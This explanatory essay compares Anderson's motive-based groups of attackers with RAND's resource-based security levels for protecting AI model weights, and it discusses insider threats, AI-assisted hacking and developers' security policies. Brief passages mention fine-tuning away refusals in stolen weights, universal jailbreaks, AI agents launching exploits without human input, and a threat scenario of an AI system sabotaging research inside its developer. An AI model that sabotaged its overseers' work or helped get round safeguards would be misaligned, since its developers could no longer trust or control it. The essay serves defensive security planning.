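# Ross Anderson's classification of attackers and the question of who might steal AI models

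## Anderson's four groups of attackers

The AI models behind chatbots and coding agents are stored as very large files of numbers, called weights. A developer produces the weights by running huge amounts of data through the model and adjusting them a little each time, and they contain whatever the model has learned to do. RAND, an American research organisation that has studied how to protect weights, points out that the spending on data, algorithms and computing power all goes into producing them.

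Most of the leading developers keep their weights on machines they control and give customers access to the model only over the internet. This gives the developer some control over what people do with it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists content filters around the model and full control over the points of access, which lets the developer enforce its usage rules. A thief who has a copy of the weights and enough computers to run it escapes these controls immediately. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, explained why in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*. Monitoring happens on the developer's service, which the thief no longer uses, and some further training removes the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

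A threat model is a defender's statement of who might attack, what they want and what they can do. In *Security Engineering*, a 2026 lecture course at the University of Edinburgh, Woods and Li start with the threat model. The engineer uses it to write a policy on what the system has to protect, then builds mechanisms to enforce the policy, then looks for assurance that all this is enough. The threat model should also specify whether to expect outsiders or insiders, meaning people such as employees or contractors who misuse their legitimate access.

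### Why Anderson sorts by motive

The Edinburgh lectures rely on a textbook of the same name by Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist who died in 2024. *Security Engineering* (third edition, 2020) covers attackers in its second chapter, *Who Is the Opponent?*, before the chapters on cryptography and access control. Anderson discusses them early because trying to protect a whole system against every possible threat would make it unaffordable or useless. A designer can make a single component, such as a cipher, withstand any reasonable adversary, but a whole working system is too complex for that. The engineer therefore has to choose which opponents to defend against and ask what each can do, what they want, how certain the answers are and how they might change over the system's lifetime.

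Anderson sorts attackers by what they want. Governments act to serve state interests, and criminals mainly for money. Researchers look for flaws out of curiosity or conscience, or for pay. The last group acts for personal reasons and mostly hurts people rather than property. He also discusses capability at length, but within each group: some governments can tap a continent's cables, while others hire a few dozen mercenaries. The biggest service firms, such as Google and Microsoft, have to worry about all four groups, and most other firms only about some.

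An older scheme from IBM ranks attackers by knowledge and means. *Tamper Resistance* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996), a paper about breaking smartcards, quotes its three classes: clever outsiders with modest equipment, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists. RAND's five categories similarly rank attackers by their resources.

The labels for Anderson's four groups changed slightly, but the groups stayed the same. Draft chapters went online between April 2019 and September 2020, and the September 2020 draft of *Who is the Opponent?* has a section called "The spooks". The published book calls that section "Spies" and follows it with "Crooks", "Geeks" and "The swamp", while the summary at the end lists "spies, crooks, hackers and bullies". Spies fill about half of the published chapter and geeks less than two pages. Anderson's announcement of the first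 draft, on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, partly explains the imbalance. Edward Snowden, a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), had leaked a huge store of its documents in 2013, and Anderson thought it odd that almost six years later nobody had tried to pull the lessons together.

### Spies

Governments use surveillance, hacking and manipulation. The best-documented are the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because Snowden exposed them. Anderson's most detailed case is Belgacom, Belgium's main telephone company, which the British agency GCHQ broke into in 2010–11. GCHQ searched its intercepted data to identify three key technical staff. When they visited sites like LinkedIn, it tampered with the traffic and took over their PCs. It then used their administrator rights to put malware on dozens of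 servers: the authentication servers to get further in, the billing servers to cover its tracks, and the core routers to reach the traffic itself. Its targets were the calls of foreigners roaming in Europe and the European Commission's phone system. Belgacom's engineers began to suspect something in 2012 and worked out what had happened in the spring of 2013. The malware started deleting itself within minutes of being discovered.

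China lacks the alliance's access to the world's cables and has relied more on hacking. Anderson describes its attackers in the 2000s as smart people with simple tools. By 2020 they were using several zero-days (flaws that a software maker has not yet found or fixed) to get into the iPhones of Uighurs. The case most relevant to a technology company is Operation Aurora, the intrusion that Google discovered in its own corporate network in December 2009. Anderson writes that the intruders were after the systems Google used to carry out wiretaps for the FBI, to learn which Chinese agents in America were under surveillance. In *Understanding Adversaries*, a chapter from Google on the same subject, Adkins, Huska and Barnason write that the widely accepted aim was long-term access to Gmail accounts, and they count at least 20 victims in fields including finance and chemicals. Both accounts describe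 espionage, but they would lead a defender to guard different machines, so knowing the general motive is not enough to decide what to protect.

Russia acts more often as a spoiler. On 27 June 2017 its military intelligence service released NotPetya, a worm hidden in updates to an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used. Inside an organisation it spread between Windows machines, encrypted their disks and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Anderson notes that the worm had no way to decrypt a victim's files, so paying did nothing. It also spread beyond Ukraine through the offices of international firms, and cost the shipping company Maersk and FedEx $300 million each.

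Other governments mostly buy capabilities they can't build. The United Arab Emirates ran its operations from a large villa in Dubai with several dozen people, some of them mercenaries. One of the team's tools could take over the iPhones of foreign statesmen.

### Crooks

Online crime makes up about half of all crime in developed countries, by volume and by value, yet Anderson estimates that police forces typically spend under one per cent of their budgets on it. Before about 2003 it was small-scale, and the person who stole a card number also bought the goods and resold them. Underground markets appeared between 2003 and 2005 and allowed criminals to specialise. Some now write malware, while others run botnets (networks of hijacked computers), send spam or get the money out. Most of the jobs are dull work in customer support and system administration. Anderson estimates that perhaps a few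 thousand people run this infrastructure, and that they take in tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars while costing everybody else many billions.

Criminals can pay to have malware installed on a thousand computers, for $10 to $15 in America or Europe and perhaps $3 in Asia. Hiring a hacker to break into a particular person's account typically costs $750. The hacker researches the target, sends several tailored phishing messages and tries the password recovery questions. The more professional ransomware gangs get into an organisation, encrypt its data and wait until days or weeks of backups are useless too before asking for money. During the pandemic, the medical school of the University of California, San Francisco paid a ransom of over $1 million.

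None of these people needs much skill of their own. A gang with money can hire the skills it lacks, so a company with something valuable to steal can't tell much about how good an attack will be from knowing that the attacker is a criminal.

### Geeks

Anderson belonged to this group and says so. Academics look for new attacks out of curiosity and for professional credit, security companies do it for publicity, and hobby hackers do it for the challenge. The Cambridge researchers' work on bank cards shows how mixed the reasons can be. People whose cards had been stolen came to them after banks refused refunds on the ground that the thief must have known the PIN. The researchers found ways to use a card without the PIN, which criminals had already discovered, and some of the victims got their money back.

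Companies used to threaten such researchers with lawsuits, so some posted flaws anonymously, and criminals could use them at once. By the early 2000s the software industry had settled on responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker some months before telling the public. Google's version, described in Woods and Li's lecture on opponents, allows 90 days. Many firms also pay bounties for bugs, and Anderson knows of more than one researcher who has earned over $1 million that way. Governments have been stockpiling flaws since 2010, when Stuxnet, the American and Israeli worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, came to light. Some firms now buy flaws from researchers and turn them into weapons to sell, which can be used to spy on a product's users.

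### The swamp

The fourth group covers abuse, such as hate campaigns, bullying, stalking and child sex abuse material. Hardly any of it takes technical skill, and some of it relies on many people acting together. One example is Gamergate, which began in August 2014 with a former boyfriend's public attack on a female game developer. People coordinated on anonymous message boards, ganged up on one target after another and drove some of them from their homes. Politicians and governments have since learned to stir up such mobs.

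Abuse by a current or former partner is the opposite case, with one attacker and one victim. According to Anderson, 27% of women and 11% of men have suffered it. The standard security advice is useless here because the abuser knows the victim's passwords and can answer all the recovery questions. An abuser who still lives with the victim can install spyware on the victim's phone or smash it. Victims need seven attempts on average to escape, and afterwards one post by a child can reveal the name of the school. Anderson wants designers to let people keep several accounts and delete items from their history without leaving any sign of the deletion. He calls this kind of abuse "the insider threat to families". Access alone lets an attacker with no budget or training beat most defences.

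### Scale, and how tools travel

Anderson judges attacks the way computer scientists judge methods, by how the resources they need grow with the size of the job. To tap one mobile phone, an attacker follows the suspect by car with radio gear, risks being noticed and loses the signal maybe a quarter of the time. An attacker who often needs taps in central Paris does better to put antennas on an embassy roof, record everything and search it later. Breaking into the phone company is better still. Each step requires more expensive equipment but makes each extra tap cheaper.

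A method with set-up cost F₁ and a cost of c₁ per target costs F₁ + c₁n in total for n targets, or F₁/n + c₁ per target. A second method with a higher set-up cost F₂ but a lower cost per target c₂ is cheaper once n exceeds (F₂ − F₁)/(c₁ − c₂). An agency that wants everybody's calls has far more targets than that, unlike a private detective with one client.

Attackers with very different means have found ways to scale up their attacks. A Chinese group reached millions of machines by putting malware into software updates from the computer maker Asus and other companies. Syrian police threatened suspects' families until the suspects gave up their passwords, then sent malware to all the suspects' contacts while the suspects were still being driven to the torture chamber. A thief who wants one company's model weights has only one target, and so gains little from being able to repeat an attack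 easily. The indirect effect is larger, because tools built to reach millions of computers will reach that company's computers too.

Attackers also acquire each other's tools, and Anderson repeats a saying of the trade that "you don't launch a cyberweapon; you share it". From March 2016 a Chinese gang was using EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows file sharing, against targets in Vietnam, Hong Kong and the Philippines, perhaps after capturing a copy and reverse-engineering it. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, which Anderson says people believe to be Russian military intelligence, published the exploit. North Korea built it into WannaCry, a worm that infected over 200,000 computers in May and closed emergency departments in British hospitals, and Russia put it into NotPetya in June.

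Anderson writes early on that spies' tools will eventually reach criminals. EternalBlue supports this less directly than it might seem to, since most of its known users in his account worked for governments, though two of them disguised their worms as ransomware. It is easier to see criminals' tools reaching spies. When Chinese spies got into about 35 of the 50 PCs in the Dalai Lama's office in 2008, they controlled them remotely with Russian crimeware. Ranking attackers by the equipment they own is also unreliable when they can rent it. In their 1996 work on smartcards, Anderson and Kuhn found that pay-TV pirates were using ion-beam machines worth several million dollars, which anyone on a low budget could rent by the hour from semiconductor companies.

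### Where the scheme strains

Attackers can also be hard to classify by motive. Anderson puts North Korea among the spies and defines crooks by their pursuit of money. But American prosecutors have charged one of North Korea's government hackers, Park Jin Hyok, over a string of bank robberies, including the theft of $81 million from the Bank of Bangladesh. Adkins and colleagues cite Park to argue that one attacker can be both spy and criminal. They classify WannaCry as an attack for financial gain, while Anderson considers it a destructive worm because it could not unlock the files of victims who paid. If experts disagree about the motive even after an indictment, a defender in the middle of an attack has little chance of determining it, so Adkins and colleagues advise studying how attackers work before worrying about who they are.

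Anderson thinks people exaggerate the difficulty of tracing attacks. The theft of 145.5 million Americans' records from the credit agency Equifax in 2017 partly supports this. No criminal use of the data ever turned up, which analysts took as a sign that a state was responsible, and prosecutors later indicted four members of the Chinese military. Who carried out an attack can also affect whether the victim gets police help or an insurance payment. After the Belgacom affair, Europol adopted a policy of helping with hacks of suspected criminal origin, which excludes hacks by governments. The food company Mondelez lost $100 million to the NotPetya worm, and its insurers refused to pay on the grounds that the worm was an act of war.

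Anderson puts activists who hack in two groups. They appear among the geeks, where they hack to annoy companies they think wicked, and in the swamp, next to the hate campaigns. This overlap is untidy but probably harmless. A bigger problem is that insiders have no group of their own. Anderson puts dishonest staff, against whom the main defence is bookkeeping, under crooks, along with whistleblowers and rival firms, the latter under the heading "CEO crimes". He discusses Snowden at length under spies, as the source for what the NSA does, and again among the whistleblowers. He also puts under spies two former Twitter employees whom American prosecutors charged with passing the account details of government critics to Saudi Arabia.

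Anderson concedes that the crimes of states, gangs and individuals overlap significantly, and claims only that motive is a "useful primary filter". He also questions whether whistleblowers belong among the threats, since many are public-spirited. Barclays' chief executive was fined £642,000 in 2018 for trying to trace one. Anderson thinks a working channel for complaints usually does more good than software that looks for leaks, and that Snowden should have had one, but an earlier NSA whistleblower, Bill Binney, had tried complaining and been arrested and harassed. Whistleblowers can also have mixed motives. Whoever copied the expense claims of British members of parliament onto a DVD sold it to a newspaper, and several politicians went to prison as a result.

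This is a good argument about remedies, since an embezzler and an employee who objects on grounds of conscience call for different treatment. It is less helpful for assessing exposure, because someone who can copy a confidential file can take it out in the same way whether they do it for money, for a foreign intelligence service or for the public good.

Teachers have revised Anderson's groups. An earlier lecture list in the University of Edinburgh's *Course Materials* makes corporate competitors a separate group alongside state actors, crooks, geeks and the swamp. In the 2026 course, Woods and Li redefine the geeks as "lawful operators" and include employees, competitors and security researchers among them, but leave malicious insiders with the crooks. Their slide on insider threats nevertheless appears in the geeks' part of the lecture, and its examples are two bankers who stole from customers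 and an FBI agent who passed information to the Soviets for two decades. Lawfulness is no better than motive for classifying insiders, since an employee who has acted lawfully can later break the law.

Adkins and colleagues make insiders a separate class, as IBM's scheme had. The class includes current and former employees, contractors, outside developers with special access, and family and roommates. Adkins and colleagues suggest listing roles, motives, actions and targets, then combining entries from each list to produce scenarios. The motives include money, ideology, vanity, revenge and accident. In one example, a stranger threatens an engineer's family until the engineer hands over sensitive material. The engineer fits none of Anderson's four groups, although the stranger does.

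## RAND's five categories, ranked by resources

RAND ranks attacks by the resources behind them, whereas Anderson starts from what attackers want. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer chooses the strongest category of operation it wants to withstand, and the security level with the same number lists the defences it will probably need.

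The main appeal of ranking attackers by resources is that a developer doesn't have to guess their motives. Many defences work the same way whatever the intruder wants. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, for instance, so a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store them slows down a spy as much as a blackmailer. A developer can also test its defences against a given level of resources, whereas there is no obvious way to test them against a motive. It can hire professional hackers, give them a fixed budget and a few months, and see how far they get.

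RAND also defined the categories because companies keep their threat models private, and officials who have to judge a company's security need terms that both sides understand. Many general security standards now let each organisation define its own requirements, which RAND considers reasonable when the organisation bears most of the loss itself. But a stolen model could harm people outside the company, and security teams left to themselves can reach very different conclusions about how much security is enough.

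### The categories and their security levels

RAND defines each category by what is available for a single operation.

| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access at the start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some professional security skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
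| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure and no access, or an insider's access | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
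| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

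The names are only examples of who might fall into a category, and the definitions take precedence. Each category includes all the abilities of the ones below it. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. OC3 therefore covers budgets from just over $10,000 to $1 million.

The budgets also exclude what the attacker has already paid for. RAND warns against judging an attack by the cost of building it from scratch, because a state that maintains a stock of zero-days spends little to reuse one. This earlier spending is the set-up cost in Anderson's argument about scale.

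An SL1 system can likely stop amateur attempts, and an SL4 system can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies. RAND uses weaker wording for SL5, which is a system that a developer could "plausibly" claim stops most OC5 operations. RAND sorted defences into levels by looking at which attackers could use each route to the weights. A defence against a route belongs at the lowest level whose matching attacker category has a realistic chance of using that route.

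The levels are cumulative and quickly become expensive. At SL2 a company keeps the weights only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3 authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the company moves the critical protections from software into hardware. At SL5 it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use. RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

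In 2024 RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take five years to develop. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that proven technology is already enough for one special case, SL5 data centers that only run finished models. These would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company selling a chatbot to the public would still have the problem RAND described in 2024.

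### Where the scores come from

RAND's main evidence comes from interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four more had worked at such companies before. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insiders.

With their help and a search of the literature, RAND listed 38 routes of attack in nine categories. The categories include running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, attacks through suppliers, physical break-ins and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. RAND included most routes because it found a real attack that had used them. It included some AI-specific routes because most of the experts who commented on them thought they were new but likely, and a few advanced ones because several experts said that states had used them but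 that the evidence was not public.

The experts then judged how feasible each route was for each category, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score represents the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only SL1 defences. An operation succeeds if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, since a real theft would usually combine several routes. Most experts commented on a minority of the routes, and RAND encouraged them to focus on the scores they thought were wrong. It discarded opinions that known cases contradicted. The published scores are therefore rough averages, which RAND describes as a "center of mass" of expert opinion.

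RAND judged eight of the routes likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals and its own staff can ignore these eight. If it later decides to keep out foreign governments too, it has to start on defences it may never have considered.

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spying, break-ins, suppliers and human intelligence. They also largely agreed on the defences at SL1 and SL2, but not on what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement affects the most expensive decisions a developer has to make. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the operations they knew of by highly resourced states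 had never become public. RAND takes this as a reason to suspect that its scores are too low, and the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking them.

The scores describe attacks on a company with weak defences, so they help to show which routes need a defence. They can't show that a company with every SL4 measure would stop an OC4 operation. The claim that it would is based on further rounds of expert comment rather than on trial attacks.

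### The number of attempts

A feasibility score applies to one operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises if many operations are likely. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single operation has a 2% chance of success. An attacker who makes fifty attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, because the probability that all fifty fail is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. An equally capable attacker who makes only five attempts has about a 10% chance.

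Real attempts on one company are not independent, so the 64% is not a forecast. The company's staff may notice the first attempt and close the gap, or the company may lack the weakness that all fifty attackers are looking for. Attackers can also learn from a failure. But a defence that works 98% of the time can still be inadequate for a company that many people want to rob.

RAND estimates that the top states can each run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, and cites a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. How many such operations target a particular AI developer depends on what the states want. Motive also affects RAND's scores, because RAND asked the experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk. A developer that adopts the scale therefore also accepts the experts' guesses about motive.

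### Insiders in the same category as crime syndicates

OC3 includes two kinds of attacker. One has ten professionals, $1 million and no access, while the other may be a single senior researcher with plenty of access and no hacking skill. RAND acknowledges that this category is more diverse than the others, but says that defending against either attacker costs about the same, even though the measures overlap only partly. SL3 therefore includes everything needed against both, and the OC3 score for each attack route is based on whichever attacker would be better at it.

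This is a good answer for a developer that intends to complete SL3, but it is less useful for one that is halfway there and has to choose between monitoring its staff and hardening its network. RAND's definition of SL2 leaves out insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had reached SL2 while any of several hundred employees could still steal the model.

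The grouping also makes attackers look easier to rank on a single scale than they are. Access can replace money and skill, as Anderson's example of the abusive partner shows, and a ranking that combines all three can't show which of them an attacker has. Unlike Anderson's groups, though, RAND's scheme gives insiders a definite place.

### The defender's own government

Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes that a foreign country is trying to copy the weights secretly. Anderson also counts a defender's own government as a possible opponent.

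RAND includes a caveat that it expects companies to find it significantly harder to secure their weights than its analysis implies in places where intelligence services have a history of using state power on their own soil. That is surely right, but it is hard to say what the scale adds in such a case. A government that can order a company to hand over a file, or send police to collect it, does not need 1,000 experts or $1 billion, or much else that the table measures.

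The higher levels also depend on the home government's help. RAND expects a company will need the national security community's help to implement all of SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes data centres that the US government and industry would own and run together, and quarterly trial attacks led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA. Such cooperation may be the only practical way to keep out a hostile foreign state. It would also give the American agencies detailed knowledge of how to get in, so a developer that worries about its own government can't treat SL5 as the safest choice in every respect.

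### Attackers who use AI

RAND measures attackers' capacity by how many people they can put to work and for how many months, but AI agents now do some of that work. Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. RAND says its scores describe feasibility at the time of writing and might change substantially.

Reports from the second half of 2026 suggest that the change has begun. In September, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reported that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described a system, discovered by Google and its security firm Mandiant, that attacked flaws without any human input. Fixes for these flaws already existed, so the organisations at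 risk were those that had been slow to update.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers use software originally designed for security testing that lets AI agents do the hacking. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

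The NCSC cautioned that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was new and that the tools gave attackers no ability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The tools were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, at least for now. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the activity. In RAND's terms, this is mostly evidence that weak attackers are completing more of the steps in attacks on companies that have neglected the measures in SL1 and SL2.

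A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* described a more serious development, warning that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC issued the warning because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that the UK AI Security Institute has built, which had no deliberately planted flaws. The result shows what the best models can do, but it doesn't measure how much they help a particular amateur.

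Direct evidence on that is thin. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reviewed experiments on how much AI helps people cause harm beyond what they could already do with search engines and ordinary software. Many of the experiments had too few participants or no control group. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one newcomer to hacking contests who worked with AI agents. The newcomer performed about as well on several challenges as intermediate competitors without agents. But this was only one person, who was already a skilled IT professional.

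The definitions in RAND's table can accommodate this better than the names can. They describe operations "comparable to" the work of a given number of people, so someone whose AI agents do the work of ten experienced professionals is running an OC3 operation, whatever their background. But a developer can no longer infer the category from the kind of attacker, for example by assuming that a hobbyist means OC1. A defence that was adequate against hobbyists in 2024 may not be adequate now.

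AI will probably narrow the gaps between the lower categories more than those between the higher ones. Cheap agents can replace hired hackers, but they can't supply legal cover, access to telephone cables or an officer who has spent years befriending an engineer. They also make each attempt cheaper, so attackers can try more often, which raises n in the calculation above. In that invented example, going from 50 attempts to 100 increases the chance of at least one success from 64% to 87%, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

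This problem affects Anderson's groups less. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. If so, a list of who wants a company's model should stay accurate for longer than a list of what each can do.

### Stealing know-how

Besides model weights, attackers may want to steal the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's scheme to this know-how. It keeps the five operational capacities and the nine categories of attack, and lists 44 routes, of which 38 come from the earlier work and six are new. The new routes include former employees and drawing information out of staff in conversation.

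Know-how is harder to guard than weights because it is in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the shortest, so limiting how fast data can leave a building does not stop them from leaking. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

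The experts rated human intelligence as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. They also considered some other routes open to everybody, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems, since these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The evidence is modest, because it comes from a workshop exercise in May 2025 in which twenty experts, three of them specialists in human intelligence, gave yes-or-no answers that the researchers converted to a five-point scale. Still, the result is plausible, and it is a problem for ranking attackers by resources. If an amateur and an intelligence agency can both get an idea by talking to a researcher at a conference, knowing their budgets doesn't help much in deciding whom to guard against.

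Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation as the main defence, splitting up the know-how so that few people have all of it. At level 2 this just means that teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. At level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which severely restricts researchers who make progress by combining ideas.

Resources matter more after the theft. A stolen training method, unlike stolen weights, is useful only to an organisation with the computing power, data and engineers to train its own model. A thief who lacks these can still sell the method to someone who has them.

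## Which attackers AI developers should be able to stop

RAND's levels describe what a developer would probably need to stop a given kind of attacker, but the developer still has to decide which attackers to stop. Some companies and security specialists would keep out criminals, rival companies and most employees, and leave determined governments for later. Others want to start work now on defences against the most capable states, because those defences take years to build.

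### Leaving out determined states

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published an unusually explicit list of attackers in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary statement of the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. The policy groups these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic said that a model under the ASL-3 Security Standard should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, Anthropic's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excluded state programmes that target it specifically, for instance with new methods of attack or by recruiting an insider, and about ten non-state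 groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks using zero-days (previously unknown software flaws).

Most of these entries would fit into Anderson's groups, but states can be in or out of scope depending on their method. A spy agency is in scope when it sends the same phishing email to thousands of companies, but out of scope when it develops a new exploit for Anthropic's servers. Neither Anderson nor RAND sorts attackers this way, although RAND comes close when it puts a capable group's low-priority jobs in a lower category than its important ones. Sorting by method is convenient for engineers, who can list the known techniques and test a system against each of them. But attackers can change methods after seeing which ones fail, so an agency whose phishing fails can switch to a method the standard doesn't cover.

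Anthropic excluded the strongest states because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do damage, not because they would be hard to stop. The main worry behind ASL-3 was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, and a large state already employs experts who can do this.

This argument is sensible for a thief who keeps the model to himself, but less convincing if copies spread, as the NSA's EternalBlue exploit did, ending up in North Korean and Russian worms. It also depends on what the model can do. In March 2025 Anthropic had already added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop such weapons. By its own reasoning, some states are among the attackers it should be able to stop once a model reaches that threshold.

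Newer abilities weaken the argument further. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies. Any intelligence agency would want those discoveries, or a model that could make more of them.

### Employees who can reach the weights

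Anthropic's list includes employees, but a footnote excludes the ones best placed to steal a model. Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic" insider risk, which it defined as the risk from people who have no access to the systems that process the weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. A junior engineer with the right permissions therefore counts as sophisticated, although the word suggests a trained spy.

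Before version 2.2, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It widened the exclusion in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and explained why in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The weapons scenarios that worried it involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that generally gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought that relatively few employees might be able to steal the weights. In its other main scenario, an AI system doing research inside the company sabotages the work, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

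The point about sabotage is fair, but the one about weapons is weaker than it looks. A single employee who posts the weights online gives everybody a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix this afterwards the way it might fix a jailbreak. Having few such employees makes a leak less likely but no less harmful.

The exclusion also puts ASL-3 below RAND's SL3, which requires a company to stop such insiders. A company that did only what Anthropic's 2025 standard required would fall short of SL3 even if it could keep out every criminal gang.

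### What the policies ask for now

The current version of Anthropic's policy, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but no longer includes the list of attackers. Anthropic found that specifying controls in advance for future models was too rigid, and the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make about its models' risks. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

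| What the model can do | Whom the industry should be able to stop | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and fairly small teams, including opportunistic thieves | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Well-resourced and well-staffed groups, which probably requires about SL4 | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model |
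| Fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Teams backed by top-tier states, and malicious insiders up to the chief executive, which probably requires about SL4 | Research on extreme security, and central logs of all critical AI development |

Anthropic now thinks that developers should be able to stop states from misusing the most capable models, but it won't promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

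SL4 looks too low for the bottom row, because it is only meant to stop states' standard operations. A model that can do the work of an entire AI research staff would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. However, Anthropic says the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers and governments that are bound by one would not have to treat each other as threats. This also sorts attackers by what they would do with a stolen model. That makes sense if the only aim is to prevent catastrophes, but a company that also wants to protect its trade secrets would still have to keep its rivals out.

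According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still treats sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-days as out of scope, and states that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the bar for defending against them. The present controls it lists include limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls.

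It also expects the problem to get worse. It is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. As it closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less than Anthropic, even allowing for the exclusions on Anthropic's list. Nevo looked at the second versions of their policies in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which is not meant to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

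### Preparing for the most capable states

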